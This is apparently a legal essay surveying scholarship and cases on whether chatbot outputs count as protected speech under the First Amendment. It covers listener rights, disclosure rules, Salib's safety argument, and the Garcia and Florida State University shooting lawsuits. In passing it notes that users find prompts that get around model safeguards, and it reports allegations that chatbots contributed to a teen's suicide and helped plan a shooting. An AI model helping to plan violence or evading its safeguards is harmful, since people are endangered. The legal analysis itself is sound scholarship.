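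Listeners also want different things. Internet trolls enjoy a cruel post because its target does not, and some bystanders enjoy hate speech. If utility to the receiver is the measure, their pleasure seems to count in favor of the speech. Collins and Skover could reply that the target's suffering counts against it as harm. But someone has to weigh the two, and Norton warns that those who see the utility in such speech may be the least likely to experience its harm. Weighing also fits badly with current law. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court called it "startling and dangerous" to make protection depend on a balance of social costs and benefits. The authors rely on established categories such as commercial speech, so judges at least do not have to strike that balance afresh in every case.

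Norton proposes that government should be able to require a truthful disclosure when speech comes from a robot. People use the source of a message to judge how far to trust it, and she argues that a speaker who hides the source usually gains at the audience's expense. She makes an exception for speakers such as whistleblowers who reasonably fear retaliation. Her main precedent is campaign finance law, where the Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld disclosure rules while striking down other regulation. *Citizens United* upheld disclosure so that voters could "give proper weight to different speakers and messages".

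A labeling requirement can be consistent with the case for coverage, which relies on the Court's statement in *Bellotti* that the value of speech does not depend on its source. Even if the source doesn't affect whether people may hear something, it can help them decide whether to believe it. A label on the paving story would leave residents free to read it, and need not expose a whistleblower, since it could identify the story as machine-written without naming anyone who helped. A court might still object that the state was forcing someone to speak, and a rule requiring a label on every sentence of a conversation would be harder to defend than one requiring a single notice at the start.

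### Changing the question

All these proposals accept that the First Amendment is the place to begin. In *Constructing AI Speech*, which the *Yale Law Journal Forum* published in April 2024, Kaminski and Jones question that habit. Their reason for denying that AI disrupts the law is that each area of law defines a technology in its own terms and for its own purposes. First Amendment law looks for speech and a speaker, so a machine without human intentions is a puzzle. They compare it with three other areas:

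- Content moderation law deals with platforms and networks, and tries to balance harm against free speech and innovation.
- Risk regulation deals with complex systems that could injure people or their dignity.
- Consumer protection law deals with businesses and customers, and aims at fair and efficient markets.

They write that AI's lack of human intent is not a problem in any of these three. A consumer protection agency looking into the talking doll would ask whether the pitch misled children. A risk regulator would ask whether Mattel had tested the doll before selling it. Neither would need to know whether the doll had a mind, or whose speech it was. The useful question for a policymaker is then which harms to prevent and which body of law would best prevent them.

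This is a more practical place to start, but the constitutional question remains. Kaminski has described how companies use the First Amendment to resist regulation. The summary of her 2025 article *From Gods to Google* in the Yale Law Journal's *Margot E. Kaminski* says that cases about religious speech have given firms "a powerful suite of deregulatory tools". If the agency fined Mattel for what the doll said, Mattel could argue that the fine punished speech, and a judge would have to decide whether the First Amendment covered the doll's words.

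## Whether protected speech needs a speaker with rights

A judge deciding whether the First Amendment covered the talking doll's words would probably start by asking whose words they were. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Peter Salib argues that the words of today's chatbots belong to nobody with free speech rights. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston and an adviser to the Center for AI Safety, fears that any other answer would endanger laws meant to prevent AI disasters. Massaro and her co-authors could accept much of what he says about speakers, because their case for coverage rests mainly on what listeners gain. So the dispute is partly about whether speech needs a rights-holder who communicates, and partly about how strong a listener's right is without one.

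### Four possible speakers

Salib first argues that a chatbot's answers are not its developer's message. He contrasts chatbots with *Papers, Please*, a video game in which the player works as a border agent for a totalitarian state. The game's designer built it to convey a view of such states, whereas the developer of a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, wants a machine that can produce text on almost any subject. GPT-4 can describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers presumably know nothing. Training a model to behave well doesn't make its answers the developer's message either. If a mother teaches her child to be kind and the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", the mother has not said that she loves Aunt Jennifer.

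The user is no better a candidate for the speaker. Salib asked GPT-4 for a haiku about fettuccine Alfredo, and the poem mentioned cream, which the traditional recipe does not contain. It would be odd to say that Salib made that mistake. A user who posts the poem adopts it as her own speech, but a law about what a system may generate applies before she has read it. Salib makes an exception for a user who asks the system to repeat her own words.

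In response to Massaro and Norton, Salib argues that the AI itself has no speech rights either. He gives the example of Belgians, who contribute to public debate, look for the truth and have autonomy worth respecting. The Supreme Court has nevertheless held that a Belgian abroad has no First Amendment rights, and in 2020 it said the same of all foreign citizens outside US territory. A speaker can therefore have everything that free speech theory values and still hold no rights. Courts have also rejected constitutional claims on behalf of orcas, an elephant and Blackie the talking cat. Salib adds that rights for AI would raise questions that no earlier extension of rights has raised, such as whether GPT-4 would get one vote or one for every copy.

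That leaves the company, OpenAI, but like Crawford, he thinks corporations have speech rights only because people do. If no person connected with OpenAI could claim a chatbot's answer as their own speech, OpenAI can't claim it on their behalf.

The 2017 *Slate* article predicted that the comparison with an editor would fail as a machine's output drifted from its programmers' intentions, and Salib's account of the developer supports that prediction. Massaro and her co-authors were writing about strong AI, but Salib finds the same failure in products already on sale, because developers neither write nor understand the rules that a model learns in training. He says Massaro and Norton got the facts of generative AI "precisely right". But his premise is less demanding than theirs, because it requires only that no person chose the words, not that the machine can think. A chatbot might therefore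 have no human speaker behind it and still be far from being a speaker itself.

Salib is less careful with their conclusion. In his introduction, he attributes to them the view that existing law leaves open the "possibility" that advanced AIs are "already entitled to their own First Amendment rights". "Already" turns their conditional claim about strong AI into a claim about the present, and "their own" turns coverage into a right that belongs to the machine. "Possibility" keeps some of their caution, and a generous reader could take "already" to mean that existing law would cover such machines if anyone built them. But Salib then rebuts the claim that "positive law currently extends First Amendment rights to sufficiently sophisticated AIs", which they did not make. His example of the Belgians is a good answer to that claim, but a much weaker one to an argument based on listeners.

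### Words that nobody meant

Salib is willing to treat a chatbot's output as speech, provided that the speaker has no rights. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, deny that it is speech. They argue that speech requires intention, and that a model predicts which words are likely to come next without intending to communicate anything. They reason that listeners can only claim a right to hear speech, but they hedge the conclusion, saying that users generally have "either weak or no" right to the output. They limit the argument to general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and accept that a developer who directs a model to produce a particular message may be speaking.

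The literary scholar Lisa Siraganian takes a similar view in *Against Theory, now with bots! On the Persistent Fallacy of Intentionless Speech*, her reply to Collins and Skover. She relies on a 1982 thought experiment by the critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. A walker on a beach finds a stanza of Wordsworth in the sand, and then a wave washes up and leaves the next stanza. The walker can suppose that someone somehow wrote the lines, or can conclude that erosion made marks that happen to look like words. In the second case there is nothing to interpret. On this view, finding the marks meaningful does not make them language, and the same is true when an iPhone owner finds Siri's answers meaningful.

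If this objection is right, it defeats the listener argument for today's chatbots. It has little force against the machine that Massaro and Norton imagined, because a machine that really thinks could presumably mean what it says. Knapp and Michaels left open whether computers can have intentions, and Siraganian treats that as a factual question whose answer still seems to be no.

It isn't obvious that a court should decide the case on intention, even for present-day chatbots. Salib notes that neuroscientists cannot yet say what consciousness requires, and he thinks judges would do better to ask the practical question of whether people get from the output what they get from speech.

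### The company as editor

Another response is that people do speak through chatbots, because a company decides what kind of chatbot to build. In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the technology think tank TechFreedom, bases this view on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described a social media company's choices about its newsfeed as the company's own expression. Barthold concedes that the Court did not strictly need this description to reach its result, but a majority of the justices joined it and meant it to guide the lower courts.

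Barthold's best example is Google's image generator, which produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings in early 2024. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared if the pictures had not reflected the company's choices. He writes that some human choice along the chain is enough, "even way, way up", and that a person need not choose each output. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land, and the First Amendment still protects his paintings.

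Salib would probably reply with his Aunt Jennifer example. He accepts that training a model may be expressive, but denies that this makes every later answer the company's speech. Which of them has the better argument seems to depend on the law. If Congress told Google how its generator must depict the Founding Fathers, it would override a choice that Google had made and the public had noticed. If Congress imposed a penalty when a model gave out the recipe for a nerve agent, it would be hard to find anyone at the company who had chosen the recipe, and the company's own guardrails would be designed to block it. Editorial control is a much better defense against the first law than the second. It could also be awkward in a lawsuit over a harmful answer, because the company would have to claim some responsibility for the answer to protect it.

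### What a listener's right is worth

Barthold and the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein both think AI speech can be protected even if the AI has no rights. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2024) thinks that AI as such has no more claim to rights than a toaster. But he imagines a law that reads "No bot may speak ill of the president." If that law were constitutional because bots have no rights, the government could control an increasingly important source of speech however it liked, which he calls an "abhorrent conclusion".

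Sunstein considers three grounds for striking down a law that silences a bot because of its viewpoint. A court might say that the First Amendment forbids the government to discriminate between viewpoints, no matter whom the law targets. Sunstein doubts this, because a law has to violate somebody's rights to violate the First Amendment. A court might instead rely on the rights of the people who made the bot, but that becomes harder as the bot becomes more independent. A law silencing Frankenstein's monster, for example, probably wouldn't violate Dr. Frankenstein's rights. The third ground is the right of people who want to hear the bot, and Sunstein thinks it would defeat the law.

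The listener's right does not protect everything a machine produces. ChatGPT wrote him an advertisement claiming that aspirin prevents cancer, and the government could forbid it just as it could if a person had written it. He is more cautious in his abstract than in his argument, calling it an unanswered question whether the First Amendment protects people who want to hear from AI.

Barthold tries to show that listeners' rights also protect the supplier. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance under which a bookseller could be convicted for stocking an obscene book even if he didn't know what was in it. A seller liable for the contents of every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Similarly, a company liable for everything its chatbot produced might make the chatbot refuse harmless questions. The comparison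 is useful, but the lawful books had human authors, so *Smith* does not show what happens when only listeners have rights.

*Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) comes closer. Stanford invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, to speak, but a federal statute barred visas for people who advocated communism, and the Attorney General refused to make an exception. Mandel had no First Amendment right to enter, but the Court accepted that the American academics who wanted to hear him had a First Amendment interest of their own. It still ruled for the government, because the Attorney General had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason.

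Sunstein emphasizes that the Court recognized the listeners' interest, and he attributes the government's victory to its unusual power to exclude foreigners. Salib answers the listener argument by emphasizing that the listeners lost. He agrees that people have a First Amendment interest in hearing AI, but he thinks this interest is weak when the speaker has no rights, so a good regulatory reason is enough to restrict what they hear.

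He offers two other cases to show that immigration does not explain the result. In *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), the Court protected a union organizer whom the government wanted to deport for his links to communism. The organizer already lived in the United States, so he had speech rights of his own. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which did not involve immigration, the Court let California prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular inmates.

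These cases support Salib less than he suggests. The organizer's presence in the country gave him speech rights, but it also made his case about removing a resident, which the government has less freedom to do than to turn away a visitor. *Pell* is not an immigration case, but it concerns prisons, where judges also usually defer to officials. The case of the communist propaganda mailed from abroad is harder for Salib to explain, because the recipients won. He says it was about making dissidents identify themselves to the government. That was certainly part of the harm, but the Court, in words that Barthold quotes, described the law as a limit on "the addressee's First Amendment rights". The precedents therefore don't settle how strong a listener's right would be against an ordinary law about chatbots.

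This disagreement is narrower than the title of Salib's article implies. If the First Amendment gives listeners even a weak claim to hear an AI, it applies to laws that restrict what the AI produces. In Massaro and her co-authors' terms, Salib has accepted a form of coverage and is arguing about protection. The First Amendment also applies under his alternative model, in which a person who uses AI to edit or brainstorm is using a tool for speech, like a loudspeaker. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws that regulate such tools.

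### Safety laws and political censorship

The choice of test matters to Salib because he thinks a good safety law has to regulate outputs. Nobody can read a model's learned rules well enough to certify them as safe, so regulators have to test what the model produces. They also need a margin for error, because users find prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A regulator might want to hold back a model that explained how to make tear gas or rat poison, because someone could coax it into explaining how to make VX, a nerve agent far deadlier than either.

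If the output is fully protected speech, a law with that margin might fail strict scrutiny because it covers too much. A ban limited to VX instructions might pass, but would do less to prevent a disaster. The rule for speech that incites crime is no easier to satisfy, because it requires the speaker to intend imminent lawbreaking, which makes little sense for a model that nobody has released yet. Under either of Salib's weaker tests, the broader law would probably survive.

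A test weak enough to allow this law could also allow Sunstein's hypothetical ban on bots that criticize the president. The statute in *Kleindienst* singled out advocates of communism, and the Court upheld its use. Salib says the government's justification must not be a pretext. But the Court refused to examine whether the Attorney General's stated reason was the real one, so Salib needs a stricter test than the one in *Kleindienst*, his main precedent.

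Sunstein has the opposite problem. His approach easily handles the ban on criticism, but he also applies the usual suspicion of content-based laws to AI, and that would include a rule about chemical weapons instructions. A court could address both men's worries by treating laws that favor a political viewpoint much more harshly than laws about physical danger. It would then have to decide how to classify rules on election falsehoods or medical advice, which are partly about harm and partly about which ideas people hear.

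### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A federal court in Florida faced both disputes in *Garcia*, the companion chatbot case. Megan Garcia's teenage son had talked with a Character.AI chatbot that imitated a queen from *Game of Thrones*, and he later took his own life. The company asked the court to dismiss her lawsuit on First Amendment grounds, arguing that the public has a right to receive information from AI whether or not any speaker has rights. Garcia's side cited *Miles v. City Council of Augusta*, the talking cat case, to argue that only persons have free speech rights.

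*Miles* was a weak answer to that argument because it concerned only Blackie's own right to speak, and nobody asked the court to consider the people on the street who wanted to hear him. The precedent counts against the claim that a chatbot has rights, but Character Technologies was relying on its users' rights.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let the lawsuit continue. She wrote that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She drew on a separate opinion in *Moody*, in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company leaves decisions about content to an LLM.

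Under Conway's approach, the company can invoke a listener's right to receive speech without showing that the chatbot has rights, but it must still show that there is speech to receive. Barthold thinks this gets the law backwards, since information can inform a reader wherever it comes from. He also notes that Barrett raised questions without answering them. His criticism has some force, but the ruling was more limited than he makes it sound. Conway did not hold that chatbots never produce speech, and a better argument later in the case might have persuaded her, but the case settled in January 2026.

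### The Florida State University suit

In autumn 2026, a widow challenged OpenAI's First Amendment defense in federal court, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, which killed her husband. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a separate suit against the company, which Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed in August.

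An argument based on listeners is awkward here because the listener was the gunman, and his interest in hearing ChatGPT's answers is an unattractive reason to deny his victims a remedy. OpenAI could reply that liability would affect every user, including people who ask about guns or campus opening hours for ordinary reasons, much as the ordinance in *Smith* affected every reader. That reply is much stronger if ChatGPT gave him facts available in any library than if it knowingly helped him work out a plan. Deciding whether it acted "knowingly" would raise the same question about a machine's state of mind that arises in defamation cases.

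A court may be able to avoid these questions. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a judge agreed, the plaintiff would lose under ordinary negligence law, and the court would not need to decide whether ChatGPT's answers were speech.
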